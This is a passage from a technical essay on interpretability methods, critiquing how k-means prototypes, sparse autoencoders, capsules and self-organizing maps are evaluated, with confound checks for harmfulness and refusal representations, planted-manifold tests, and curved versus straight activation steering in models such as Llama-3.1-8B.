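| Two public Gemma Scope transcoders | 79.3 and 87.0% |

K-means did as well as the trained transcoders. In a harder task, where the judge had to match clusters with the neurons most closely tied to them, k-means scored 76.4 percent and the other methods scored between 59.8 and 73.1 percent. Shabalin and Piotrowski call this surprising and say it needs more scrutiny.

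A judge can score highly on the easier task without any clusters, by telling apart distant parts of a continuum. Suppose a neuron's contexts varied continuously around a ring, and k-means cut the ring into 16 arcs. Two arcs picked at random would be neighbours 2 times in 15. If the judge was right half the time on neighbouring arcs and always right on the rest, it would score 14/15, or 93.3 percent, which happens to match the figure for k-means.

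A more demanding version would use only neighbouring clusters and add a control. For each boundary between two clusters, the experimenter would make another cut through the middle of one of them, then give the judge contexts from equally far on either side of each cut. If the clusters are separate, the judge should do clearly better at the boundaries than at the artificial cuts. If they are parts of a continuum, it should do equally well at both.

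## Whether the shape belongs to the concept or to the data set

Clusters can be well separated and recur in every sample, yet reflect how the data set was built rather than the concept. Suppose a researcher collects harmful requests, runs k-means on their activations and gets four prototypes. These may correspond to four kinds of harm, or to four topics, prompt lengths, templates or source data sets. The researcher cannot distinguish these cases using quantization error, neighbourhood measures or stability, because all three are computed only on inputs that contain the concept.

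### When the clusters are topics

Take 200 requests on two topics.

| Topic | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 90 | 10 |
| Cooking | 10 | 90 |

Suppose the layer we study separates the topics but contains no information about harm. K-means with K = 2 then puts one prototype on each topic. If we name the chemistry prototype "harmful" and the other "harmless", the names match the labels for 180 of the 200 requests, or 90 percent.

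Shuffling the labels within each topic is a better check than shuffling them among all 200 requests. Shuffling among all the requests lowers agreement to 50 percent, give or take 3.5 points, so 90 percent looks overwhelmingly significant. But this shows only that the clusters and the labels are related, and here they are related through the topic. After a shuffle within each topic, chemistry still has 90 harmful requests and cooking still has 10, so agreement is always exactly 90 percent, the same as with the real labels.

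Shuffling also shows how much of a score doesn't depend on the structure being tested. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) measures how much concept activation is shared between languages. Near the top of Qwen3-32B, the real and shuffled values are largely the same because some concepts are always active. The paper therefore uses the difference between the two values.

Many researchers fit prototypes to harmful requests alone, so they have no labels to shuffle. They can instead fit the same number of prototypes to harmless requests on the same topics and compare the two sets.

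| Topic | Harmful | Harmless | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | (6, 0, 2) | (6, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Finance | (0, 6, 2) | (0, 6, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Computing | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 3) |

The harmful and harmless prototypes form almost the same triangle (the sides are 8.5, 6.1 and 6.1 for harmful, and 8.5, 6 and 6 for harmless), so the triangle comes from the topics, although the harmful prototypes alone could suggest three kinds of harm. Only the last column reflects harmfulness, and it is a single direction with a longer step for computing. Real models may be similar, since *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* found that classifiers for many kinds of harmful content used nearly the same direction.

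If the differences point in different directions for different topics, harmfulness itself might have several parts, but noise also makes the directions differ. Suppose the true difference has length 1 and is the same for every topic, and the activations have the same noise as in the earlier ring example, with a total variance of 10. With 50 requests in each cell of the table, the noise adds 0.4 to the squared length of each measured difference. The cosine between the measured differences for two topics is then about 1/1.4, or 0.71, instead of 1. A fair baseline is the cosine between differences measured on two separate sets of requests about one topic, with 50 per cell in each set.

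### Harmless rewrites of harmful prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, made a matched comparison on real prompts by having GPT-4o rewrite harmful ones with harmless content but the same grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. In PCA plots for three models, the rewrites clustered with the harmful originals, while prompts from other sources formed separate clusters.

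Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers to separate harmful prompts from ordinary instructions. The classifiers were at least 98.6 percent accurate on the original prompts, but recognised only 8 to 37 percent of the rewrites as harmless. When GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites into a different form with the same content, the figure rose to between 83 and 100 percent. A simple classifier that counts words and short word sequences, without using a language model's activations, scored 84 to 100 percent on the original data.

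This is strong evidence that the form of the prompts mostly determines the visible shape, but it does not show that the activations lack information about harm. A PCA plot shows only the directions of greatest variation, and the classifiers were never trained on harmless prompts written in the form of the harmful ones, so they could learn to detect form instead of harm. When asked directly, the same models correctly labelled at least 96.5 percent of the prompts in two harmful data sets.

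The rewrites are also an incomplete control. Replacing a bomb with bread changes the topic as well as the harm, so even a clear gap between originals and rewrites could come from the difference between weapons and food. A closer match would keep both the form and the topic, for example by asking how to dispose of a bomb.

### Leaving out a whole data set

Researchers usually combine prompts from several collections, each with its own style. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) studied 105,000 prompts from 18 such data sets. A linear classifier identified the source of a prompt from the last-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B with 89 percent accuracy, compared with about 14 percent for always guessing the largest data set.

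Fomin then trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts and measured their AUC, the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The AUC was 0.996 when every data set appeared in both the training and the test data. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin left each data set out of training in turn. The AUC for three other models fell from above 0.99 to between 0.829 and 0.920. The Llama classifier detected only 43 percent of the prompts in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, when it was trained without that data set.

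The same procedure works for prototypes. A researcher can fit them without one data set, then check whether that data set's harmful activations land near the prototypes that stand for harm and whether they link the same neighbours. The researcher can also count how many of each prototype's activations come from each data set. If nearly all of them come from one data set, the prototype probably stands for that data set.

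If every source in a collection supplies only one label, no analysis can separate the effect of the label from the effect of the source. After Fomin merged two related sets, 11 of the remaining 17 each contained only malicious or only harmless prompts. Shuffling labels within those 11 would change nothing, so only the six mixed sets can help separate harm from source.

Projecting out the source does not reliably fix the problem either. When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best predicted the data set, accuracy on left-out data sets fell by 1.75 percentage points. Removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points. The effect of removing the predictive directions varied widely, from a gain of 21 points on one data set to a loss of 34 on another. Source and harm seem to share some directions, so removing the source also removes some information about harm.

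An untrained network is another useful control. In the LessWrong post *harmfulness directions in olmo*, classifiers for several kinds of harm had an AUC of about 0.9 near the start of the model's training, when it had learned almost nothing. The likely explanation, according to the post, is that a few telltale words separate the classes. If prototypes from an untrained network are arranged like those from the trained one, the arrangement probably comes from the words in the prompts.

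High classifier accuracy on clusters is not evidence that the clusters match a concept. Bíla and Farkaš (*In Search of Meaning*) trained classifiers on the layers of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Classifiers for clusters found in a layer were more accurate than classifiers for concepts that people had labelled. They attribute this to clusters consisting of nearby points to begin with.

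### Capsule Lens

In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) tested fitted regions on examples with and without the concept. They fitted about 260,000 regions, one for each concept at each layer, in models for images and text.

A capsule is a cone around an axis, cut off by an inner and an outer sphere. The fit takes three steps.

1. Scale each of the concept's activations to length 1, average them, and scale the average to length 1. This is the axis a.
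2. Find the largest cosine distance s between any fitting example and the axis. This is the width of the cone.
3. Find the lengths of the shortest and longest fitting examples, n_low and n_high.

The capsule is then the set of all x with

1 − cos(x, a) ≤ s and n_low ≤ |x| ≤ n_high

A capsule consists of one prototype, which is its axis, and a boundary. The visual concepts were 1,000 labels for objects and regions in photographs. The text concepts included about 1,000 defined by particular words, 43 based on human labels of meaning, and 18 from mathematics problems. Tang and colleagues fitted each capsule to 50 examples and tested it on 50 others.

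On average, the capsules contained 94.3 percent of the new examples. This sounds impressive, but almost any set of activations would give the same result. Draw 51 examples at random from one source and set one aside. It is outside the cone fitted to the rest only if it is the farthest of the 51 from the axis, which has a probability of about 1/51. It is outside the range of lengths only if it is the shortest or the longest, which has a probability of 2/51. If angle and length are independent, the expected coverage is

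(50/51) × (49/51) ≈ 0.942

The same reasoning predicts coverage of 0.888 for 25 fitting examples and 0.970 for 100, and Tang and colleagues measured 0.878 and 0.971. Coverage here mostly measures the number of fitting examples. Fifty unrelated photographs would give equally high coverage, provided the test photographs came from the same mixture.

The second score brings in negatives, examples without the concept. If ρ⁺ is the share of new positives inside the capsule and ρ⁻ the share of negatives inside it, the disentanglement score is

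D = ρ⁺ / (ρ⁺ + ρ⁻)

With equal numbers of examples with and without the concept, D is the share of examples inside the capsule that have the concept, and chance is 0.5. Solving for ρ⁻ gives ρ⁺(1 − D)/D, which is used to calculate the last column below. The values in that column are approximate because they are based on averages over many capsules.

| Concepts and model | Coverage | D | Negatives inside |
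|---|---|---|---|
| Visual, Qwen2-VL-2B (language layers) | 0.947 | 0.507 | 92% |
| Visual, CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.941 | 0.551 | 77% |
| Human-labelled text, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.937 | 0.566 | 72% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.932 | 0.607 | 60% |
| Word-based, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.950 | 0.786 | 26% |

In the language layers of Qwen2-VL, a visual concept's capsule contains about 95 percent of the pictures with the concept and 92 percent of those without it, so it is nearly useless as a description of the concept. Coverage is almost the same in every row, so it doesn't show the difference between the first row and the last.

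Part of the problem is that the boundary depends on the most extreme examples. When Tang and colleagues instead set the boundary using the 80th percentile of the angles and the central 80 percent of the lengths, average coverage fell from 0.943 to 0.609 and D rose from 0.583 to 0.673. By the same formula, the share of negatives inside fell from about 67 to 30 percent. The choice of origin may also matter, because cosines depend on it and Tang and colleagues did not subtract the mean of all activations before measuring angles.

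Word-based concepts score best, but the network receives the word itself as input, and D for these concepts generally decreases towards the later layers. The high score may therefore largely reflect the identity of the word. The score also depends on the negatives, which Tang and colleagues only required to lack the concept. A capsule for harmful chemistry requests could score well against recipes and poorly against harmless chemistry questions, and only the second test would give much evidence about whether the capsule captures harm.

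Tang and colleagues also plot the share of examples that lie within a given distance of the axis. For "stripes" in CLIP, the curve has two steep rises with a flat stretch between them, which they interpret as two clusters. Two groups at different distances from the axis would produce this curve. But if two clusters are equally large and equally compact, the axis runs midway between them, so both lie at the same distance from it and the curve rises only once. Because the curve can miss clusters in this way, it can't replace a plot or a test of the activations themselves.

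### Where a concept lies on a self-organizing map

Comparing a concept with the rest of the data is an older idea. d'Aquin (2023), in *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps*, trained a 15×15 SOM on each layer's activations for a whole data set, then recorded which units were the best match for examples of a concept. If P(u) is the share of the concept's examples at unit u, and Q(u) the share of all examples there, the relative entropy is

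R = Σ_u P(u) log(P(u)/Q(u))

R is zero if the concept's examples are distributed over the map exactly as the whole data set is, and it grows as they concentrate in units where other examples rarely fall.

The first test network predicted from painters' biographies whether a major museum displayed their work, with 72.6 percent accuracy. d'Aquin assumed that its two output classes should become more distinct towards the output, and compared four measures on that basis: relative entropy, the inverse of the entropy of P, the best match between any one unit and the concept, and the cosine distance between P and Q. Only relative entropy rose consistently for both classes, from 0.039 to 0.52 across the values reported. It again broadly behaved as expected on a larger network that estimated people's ages from photographs.

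Comparing P with Q tests specificity, which coverage alone does not. But the comparison does not measure arrangement, because the sum stays the same if the units swap places on the grid. The confound in the table of chemistry and cooking requests can also affect it. With one unit per topic, harmful requests have P = (0.9, 0.1) against Q = (0.5, 0.5), so R is 0.37 even though the units contain no information about harm. With equal numbers of requests in all four cells, R would be zero.

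Small groups can also look concentrated by chance. If the whole data set spreads evenly over the 225 units, 30 examples picked at random occupy at most 30 of them. Their expected R is about 2.1 with natural logarithms, four times the highest value for the output classes. The expected R falls to about 0.8 for 151 examples, the number of French painters in the data, and to 0.12 for 1,000. Some of the artistic movements that d'Aquin ranked had little more than 20 painters, so a high rank may partly reflect a small group. Scoring random groups of the same size would show how much.

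Later work has mostly asked other questions. Piras and colleagues apply the SOM to refusal in language models, but they use its nodes as directions instead of comparing how the concept's inputs and other inputs are spread over them. Tang and colleagues make that comparison, but use one region per concept instead of a map.

### Layer and token position

The same prompts can also produce different shapes in different layers of a network. *How Language Models Make Analogies* (2026) reports that individual neurons mix topic, language and more abstract patterns, in proportions that change with depth. In Qwen3.8-27B and several other models, the abstract patterns are strongest in the middle layers. In the Gemma 4 models, this arrangement appears only in the first layers. Prototypes may therefore follow topics at one depth and something else at another, and the right depth to examine may differ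 between models.

Token position matters just as much. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. Their instructions covered all four combinations of harmful or harmless and refused or accepted. The first position mainly reflected whether an instruction was harmful, and the second whether the model would refuse it. If they had used only harmful instructions that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted, the two properties would have coincided, and clusters at either position could have been mistaken for clusters of harmfulness.

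No token position is best for every data set. Fomin's classifier detected 65 percent of HarmBench prompts from the last token of the whole prompt and 43 percent from the last token of the user's message. For a collection of attacks hidden in emails, it detected 29 percent from the last token of the whole prompt and 71 percent from the last token of the user's message.

*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) compared positions within single prompts. Classifiers trained on the last token missed some harmful requests embedded in longer text. In all 279 missed prompts where Doda could locate the request, the same classifier detected harm at the request's own tokens. A map of last-token activations would place these prompts according to what the network still represents at the end, which may be quite different from what it represented while reading the request.

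A better check than pooling all the tokens is to fit prototypes separately at each position, with matched harmless prompts at the same position, and see whether the shape remains. When Doda pooled the tokens by taking the highest score at any position, the classifiers flagged every harmful prompt, but also every prompt in a set of harmless ones.

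## Tests on shapes whose true form is known

When prototypes score badly on real prompts, the cause may be the prototypes, the prompts or the measure. A researcher can test the measure by planting a shape in artificial data and checking whether the measure detects it.

1. Choose some shapes, such as circles and spheres, and sample points from them.
2. Add what would obscure them in a real network, such as other concepts that are active at the same time, correlations between concepts, and noise.
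3. Fit the method without giving it the true shapes.
4. Calculate how close each fit comes to the planted shapes.
5. Check whether the measure ranks the fits in the same order. Include a perfect fit and some deliberately spoiled ones.

Some popular measures fail the last step. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, and added a perfect SAE that used the true directions. One common measure scores an SAE by how well deleting a few of its features removes a misleading cue from a classifier. The perfect SAE scored lower on this measure than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When 500 features were deleted instead of ten, better SAEs tended to score worse, with a rank correlation of −0.64.

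Another measure, which tests how accurately a few features identify a property, mostly tracked the SAEs' true quality. But at one common setting, nearly every trained SAE scored above 99 percent, even though their average match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Such a measure therefore can't rank SAEs that fit well, though it can detect a bad fit.

An easier check needs only pairs of correct and incorrect explanations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) took correct explanations of 80 artificial features and made an incorrect version of each by swapping the inputs that activate the feature strongly with those that activate it moderately. The correct explanation received the higher score in all 80 cases with the paper's own scoring method and in 67 with a method that sorts activations into fixed bins. Methods that consider only whether a feature fires gave it the higher score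 in at most 22 cases, because the swap doesn't change whether the feature fires.

### Forty-eight manifolds in 128 dimensions

Bhalla and colleagues planted curved shapes. They model an activation as a sum of points on several manifolds:

x = Σ_{i∈S} m_i + ε

S is the small set of manifolds that are active for an input, m_i is a point on manifold i, and ε is noise. For example, the representation of a sentence about a cold Tuesday might combine a point on a weekday circle with a point on a temperature curve. If every manifold is a straight ray, the manifold model becomes the familiar model with one direction per concept. Bhalla and colleagues use the manifold model to define their measures and do not claim that real networks follow it.

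They used eight types of manifold, which span different numbers of dimensions:

- one for line segments
- two for circles and flat disks
- three for spheres, Möbius strips, helices and Swiss rolls (sheets rolled into a spiral)
- four for tori

Bhalla and colleagues made six versions of each of the eight types of manifold, 48 in total. They scaled the manifolds to the same size and placed each at a random orientation in a 128-dimensional space. Every data point was the sum of points from four manifolds, with almost no noise. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 512 features on 2 million of these points, varying k, the number of features that could be active at once, from 3 to 25.

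The 48 manifolds span 126 dimensions in total, so they could just fit into the space without overlapping. Because they are oriented randomly, they do overlap and interfere somewhat, but a language model probably has to fit far more concepts into each layer.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

An SAE can represent a manifold in three ways.

| | Features used for the manifold | Which of them fire |
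|---|---|---|
| Capture | About as many as the dimensions it spans | All of them, at every point |
| Shattering | Many more | One or a few at each point, with little overlap |
| Dilution | Many more | Overlapping groups that change along the manifold |

To test for capture, Bhalla and colleagues used a restricted R², which measures how well a few features reconstruct one manifold's contribution.

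1. Take the inputs for which the manifold is active, and look up its true contribution m to each.
2. Find the feature direction that explains most of the variance of these contributions, remove what it explains, and repeat until there are n directions.
3. Set all other features to zero and reconstruct the contribution, m̂, from the n that remain.
4. Compute R² = 1 − Σ|m − m̂|² / Σ|m − m̄|², where m̄ is the mean contribution.

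If two features capture a circle, R² is 1 for n = 2. If an SAE instead divides the circle among twelve features, each firing on its own 30-degree arc, all twelve together explain 98 percent of the variance, but any two explain only 16 percent. Ordinary reconstruction error would hardly distinguish the two SAEs.

In the experiment, the restricted R² peaked near k = 4 active features. At lower k, unrelated manifolds shared features, and at higher k, many redundant features fired at each point.

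The peak, however, probably does not mark full capture. Four active manifolds span 10.5 dimensions on average, while k = 4 leaves only one feature for each manifold. Bhalla and colleagues found the clearest groups of features that fire together at k between about 8 and 16, a range that includes 10.5. The definition of capture is also slightly too strict for standard SAEs, whose features cannot take negative values. Two such features can reconstruct only a wedge covering less than half of the plane, so a circle around the origin needs at least three.

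One supporting measure can fail to detect shattering. It counts the features that fire on at least 10 percent of a manifold's points. In the shattered circle, each feature fires on about 8 percent of the points, so the count would be zero.

### The same test on Llama

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and analysed those that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. They tested nine concepts, including days, years, temperatures, colours and political bias. The restricted R² rose as they allowed more features, and levelled off only when there were many more features than dimensions in each manifold. They conclude that the SAEs spread these shapes over many redundant features, even though they reconstruct the activations well overall.

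This result is weaker than the artificial one because nobody knows how much of a real activation comes from the concept. For instance, the weekday prompts also varied the time of day, so some of the additional features may represent the time. Averaging the activations for each day before the test would remove most of this variation.

Dilution is still plausible for other reasons. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves that SAEs split a multi-dimensional concept when each feature has only one direction. Individual features in Llama also looked like fragments. For calendar years, most SAEs had some features for the last digit, which fired once every ten years, and others for the decade.

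Different SAEs produced different fragments that together formed the same shape. Their feature directions matched poorly, but their activations on the points of a given manifold matched well. Similarly, prototypes fitted to an evenly filled circle can shift around it from one fit to the next.

### Finding the features that belong together

If a manifold is spread over many features, researchers have to work out which ones belong to it. The angles between feature directions are an unreliable guide, although Engels and colleagues used them to find the weekday circle in GPT-2. Two features that capture a circle can be perpendicular, but in thousands of dimensions unrelated features are nearly perpendicular too. In the shattered circle, the cosine between features ranges from 0.87 for neighbours to −1 for opposites.

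Bhalla and colleagues therefore looked at which features fire together. They set s_a to 1 if feature a fires and −1 if it does not, and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{a<b} J_ab s_a s_b + Σ_a h_a s_a)

The term h_a accounts for how often feature a fires. The coupling J_ab is zero if features a and b are independent given the states of all other features. It is positive for features that fire together, as in capture, and negative for features that exclude each other, as in shattering. A coupling of either sign is evidence that the two features belong to the same manifold.

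One comparison of methods used the three features most closely tied to each of three concepts in Llama: colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one feature fires when another does) separated the three groups most clearly. Neither decoder cosine similarity, which compares feature directions, nor the correlation between activation strengths separated them.

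Random guessing would sort nine features into the right three groups once in 280 tries, so the result is probably not luck. But the nine were chosen with the help of labels, and they are a very small sample from dictionaries of at least 32,768 features. Detecting exclusion also takes a lot of data. If one of the 48 artificial manifolds were shattered into twelve equal parts, each feature would fire on 0.7 percent of inputs. Two unrelated features with that rate would fire together about 48 times in a million inputs, or about once in 20,000. A few thousand prompts are therefore too few to distinguish features that exclude each other from features that are unrelated.

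Without labels, the Ising method also found groups for temperature, colours, political bias and uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues had not been looking for the last group. They still call such grouping a workaround, because features that respond to several concepts make the couplings less clear.

### Good reconstruction, wrong parts

Other recent benchmarks plant straight directions, which should be the easiest case for an SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, four kinds of SAE all explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43 percent.

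Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma-2-2B. In some, they fixed the directions or firing patterns partly or wholly at random values. These scored almost as well as ordinary SAEs on explained variance (0.79 against 0.85) and on how well a language model could explain the features (0.87 against 0.90). Prototype studies could use a similar baseline by scoring randomly drawn activations as prototypes alongside the fitted ones.

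*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses more realistic artificial data. Some of its 16,384 directions fire far more often than others, some tend to fire together, and some fire only when a broader one does, as "dog" implies "animal". The SAEs that reconstructed the data best were again poor at recovering the true directions. Packing the directions more tightly even improved these SAEs' reconstruction, but it made their recovery worse. They select features one after another and apparently reduce the error by using accidental overlaps between directions.

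For curved shapes, the closest successor to the test by Bhalla and colleagues is in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), by Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, an overlapping team. They planted 128 shapes, half straight and half curved, in a space of 128 dimensions. The shapes would need roughly 240 dimensions to stay separate, so they have to overlap. The table shows how much of a shape's variance each method recovered with its best-matching unit. For the ordinary SAE, a unit was a group of as many features as the shape has dimensions.

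| Method | Average R² |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.99 |
| Block-sparse methods (three versions) | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| SMixAE, another method with multi-dimensional units | 0.71 |
| Ordinary SAE | 0.53 |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 0.38 |

A block-sparse method turns on a few groups of directions at a time and allows any combination within each group. Fel and colleagues generated the data in the same way, so the method's success is unsurprising. The mixture failed mostly because it assigns each activation to one region, while these activations are sums of points on four shapes. When Fel and colleagues kept the mixture's fitted regions but added up several of them for each activation, R² rose to 0.88, which shows that the regions had mostly found the right subspaces.

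### From features to prototypes

K-means makes the same assumption, so it has the same problem. Suppose an activation is the sum of a point on a weekday circle and a point on a second circle in a perpendicular plane, both with radius 1. A prototype close to such activations lies about 1 away from the weekday circle because it also includes a point on the second circle. Bhalla and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Covering every combination of eight positions on each circle takes 64 prototypes, and with four circles it would take 4,096. If the second circle had three times the radius, k-means with K = 8 would do best by spreading all eight prototypes around it, and the prototypes would not show the weekday circle.

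Labels solve much of this problem. If the other concepts vary independently of the weekday, averaging all the Tuesday activations gives Tuesday's point plus an offset that is the same for every day, so the means for the seven days have the right shape. This assumption fails if, for example, most of the Sunday prompts are about church. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) relies on the same independence to isolate a concept before examining its shape. Its method finds smooth functions of a labelled value, such as a release date, that a linear map can predict from the activations, and then estimates the direction that encodes each function.

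Co-activation can't show which k-means prototypes belong to the same manifold, because k-means assigns each activation to exactly one prototype. Any two prototypes therefore exclude each other, and every k-means result would look like shattering if judged by its couplings. Linking the two prototypes nearest to each activation is a better guide to which prototypes belong together.

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show that requiring several features of a standard SAE to fire together cannot isolate a concept that surrounds another, because the region where they all fire is convex. The region nearest to a k-means prototype is also convex, so covering a ring around another concept always takes several prototypes.

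Bhalla and colleagues also define success for methods that represent a manifold by points. Every point in use must lie within a distance ε of the manifold, and every part of the manifold must lie within ε of a point in use. A researcher can check this two-way coverage exactly on planted data.

### Planting a circle, clusters and a Gaussian

All eight manifold types in the test by Bhalla and colleagues are connected shapes, so the test cannot show whether a method wrongly finds a continuous curve in data made of separate clusters. A test for prototypes should include both connected shapes and separate clusters, along with data that has no structure.

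Real activations can supply the background. Take a few thousand from prompts that have nothing to do with the concept, and choose two perpendicular directions u and v. To each activation, add s(au + bv), where s sets the size of the planted shape and (a, b) is a random point from one of three distributions:

- **Circle:** (cos θ, sin θ), with θ spread evenly over 360 degrees.
- **Clusters:** seven groups evenly spaced around the same circle, each with a standard deviation of 0.07 in both directions.
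- **Gaussian:** a and b independent, each with variance 1/2.

The three have the same mean and almost the same covariance, so their PCA variances are too similar to distinguish them. The background keeps the very large coordinates, correlations and uneven variances of a real layer. The table shows what seven k-means prototypes should give when the planted shape is large enough to dominate the background.

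| Measure | Circle | Clusters | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 93% | 99% | 78% |
| Links between prototypes | Ring | Ring | Six around one, all linked to it |
| Remaining variance along the best local direction | 99% | 50% | 50 to 56% |
| Prototypes in a new sample | Slide around the circle | Return to the same places | Outer six turn around the middle one |
| Best K with eight times the data | Doubles | Stays at seven | Nearly triples |

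No single row is enough to tell all three shapes apart. The links separate the Gaussian from the circle and the clusters, but telling the circle from the clusters takes one of the last three rows. Topographic error could be the same for all three shapes. If a SOM with seven nodes in a closed chain forms a regular heptagon, its topographic error is zero on every shape, because the two nodes nearest to any point in the plane are next to each other in the chain.

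The researcher should then reduce s until the planted shape has about as much variance as the real concept, repeat the test with new random directions, and count how often each measure identifies the right shape. If a measure cannot distinguish the three shapes at that size, its result for the real concept means little.

Researchers can check which claim a measure tests by deliberately damaging a good fit. Moving all seven prototypes halfway towards the centre of the circle worsens coverage, so it should raise quantization error but leave topographic error unchanged. Shuffling the prototypes along the chain disrupts their arrangement, so it should raise topographic error but leave quantization error unchanged. To test specificity, researchers can plant the same circle in prompts with the concept and in matched prompts without it. A good measure should then show that the circle is not specific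 to the concept.

Fel and colleagues used a planted circle to check one of their findings. In InceptionV1, an older image model, they found a group of directions that represents the orientation of curves. As they rotated a curve through a full turn, a wave repeating once per turn accounted for 59 percent of the variation in this group, a wave repeating twice for 18 percent, and a wave repeating three times for 12 percent. The two faster waves could have been a product of the fitting, so they passed a plain circle with matching noise through the same fitted group. The faster waves then accounted for only 0.04 percent each, which is strong evidence that they come from the network.

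### Shapes nobody thought to plant

The main weakness of these tests is that the tester chooses the shapes. Bhalla and colleagues describe Llama's activations for places as a branching tree, but their eight types of shape do not include a tree. Methods also favour certain shapes. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that every SAE design assumes something about how a network represents concepts, which affects the concepts the SAE can detect. If the tester makes the same assumption when planting shapes, the method will look better than it is.

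Small changes to the artificial data can reverse a test's conclusion about a measure. The measure that ranked the perfect SAE below 11 others had correlations with true quality ranging from +0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin tested it on reasonable variations of the same artificial model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also warn that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to model, which they call "unknown unknowns".

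Failing such a test is therefore more informative than passing it. There is little reason to trust a measure on refusal if it cannot detect a clean circle, but a measure that detects the circle may still fail on a cone or a tree. The best shapes to plant are those proposed by rival descriptions of the concept under study. For refusal, these might be a single direction, a few clusters and a cone, each at a realistic size. Less regular shapes would also help. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) passed random noise through small neural networks to make curved manifolds of 5 and 10 dimensions in a 100-dimensional space, then checked whether a method found the manifolds' correct number of dimensions.

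Planted shapes cannot test the claim of use, because the network never learned to compute with them.

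## Whether the network uses the recovered geometry

Prototypes can cover the activations, have the right neighbours and belong to the concept even if the network computes its output from something else. To test whether the network uses the recovered geometry, researchers change the activation h at one layer and compare the model's output with and without the change.

### Moving an activation between prototypes

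The simplest test moves an activation from one prototype, m_a, to another, m_b. There are two ways to do it:

replace: h* = m_b

shift: h* = h + (m_b − m_a)

If the answer changes from Monday to Thursday, the positions of those two prototypes affect the output. But a replacement and a shift can have effects of different sizes. In the noisy ring from the earlier sections, with radius 1 and a total noise variance of 10, a real activation has a length of about 3.3 and a prototype a length of about 1. The next block rescales every activation to a fixed length, so a replacement makes the ring coordinates about 3.3 times their usual size. A shift keeps the noise, so the coordinates stay at their usual size.

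Neither version tests the shape between the prototypes. To test it, researchers move the activation from one prototype to another in small steps, either along a curve through the prototypes in between or along a straight line. If the network relies on the curve, outputs along the curve should resemble the network's ordinary outputs more than outputs along the straight line do.

The comparison is informative only where the two paths differ. For seven evenly spaced days on a ring of radius 1, they differ as follows.

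| Days apart | Curved length divided by straight length | Largest gap between the paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1.38 | 0.78 |

The two paths almost coincide between neighbouring days, so similar outputs on both would not be evidence against a ring. *PersonaManifold* (2026), which steers language models between personas, uses the ratio in the second column to predict where a curved path will help.

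*Curveball Steering* (2026) compared curved and straight steering on artificial manifolds with adjustable curvature. Curved steering did better when the curvature was high. At a fixed curvature, stronger steering pushed points further off the manifold. The scores were distances to the data and to the centre of the target class, so they show which path stays near the data, but not whether leaving the data changes a network's output.

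### Days, colours and temperatures

Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 19 through days, colours, temperatures and other concepts. They divided each concept's range into five to ten bins, averaged the activations in each bin, and placed five to ten points on the straight line from each average to the next. They subtracted the concept's overall mean from each point and added the result to the activation of one base prompt. The model's probabilities for words such as "red" and "blue", or "freezing" and "hot", changed smoothly along the path.

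The result is good evidence that the model's output depends on these regions of activation space, but weak evidence that the curve matters, because the experiment, as described, doesn't compare the curve with a straight path or with a random path of the same length. Any gradual move from the activations for cold weather to those for hot weather might change the probabilities smoothly.

The procedure also suits lines better than rings. A prompt from the middle of the temperature scale lies near the mean, so adding the offsets roughly retraces the line. But no weekday prompt lies near the centre of the weekday ring. Adding the offsets to a base prompt on the ring produces a second ring, shifted by one radius, that crosses the first at only two points.

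### Manifold steering

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues compared curved and straight paths directly. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?", and intervened at layer 28, near the output. They fitted one smooth curve through the average activations for each answer and another through the average output probabilities.

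They then moved activations from one answer to another in 50 steps. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability passed from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn. On the straight path it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became likelier than any single answer. To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues took the distance from each output p to the nearest point q on the output curve,

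−log Σ_i √(p_i q_i)

and added up the 50 distances. A lower total means more natural outputs.

They also ran the test in reverse. They picked a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. The search started from the straight line. An R² of 1 in the table would mean that a path lies exactly on the activation curve.

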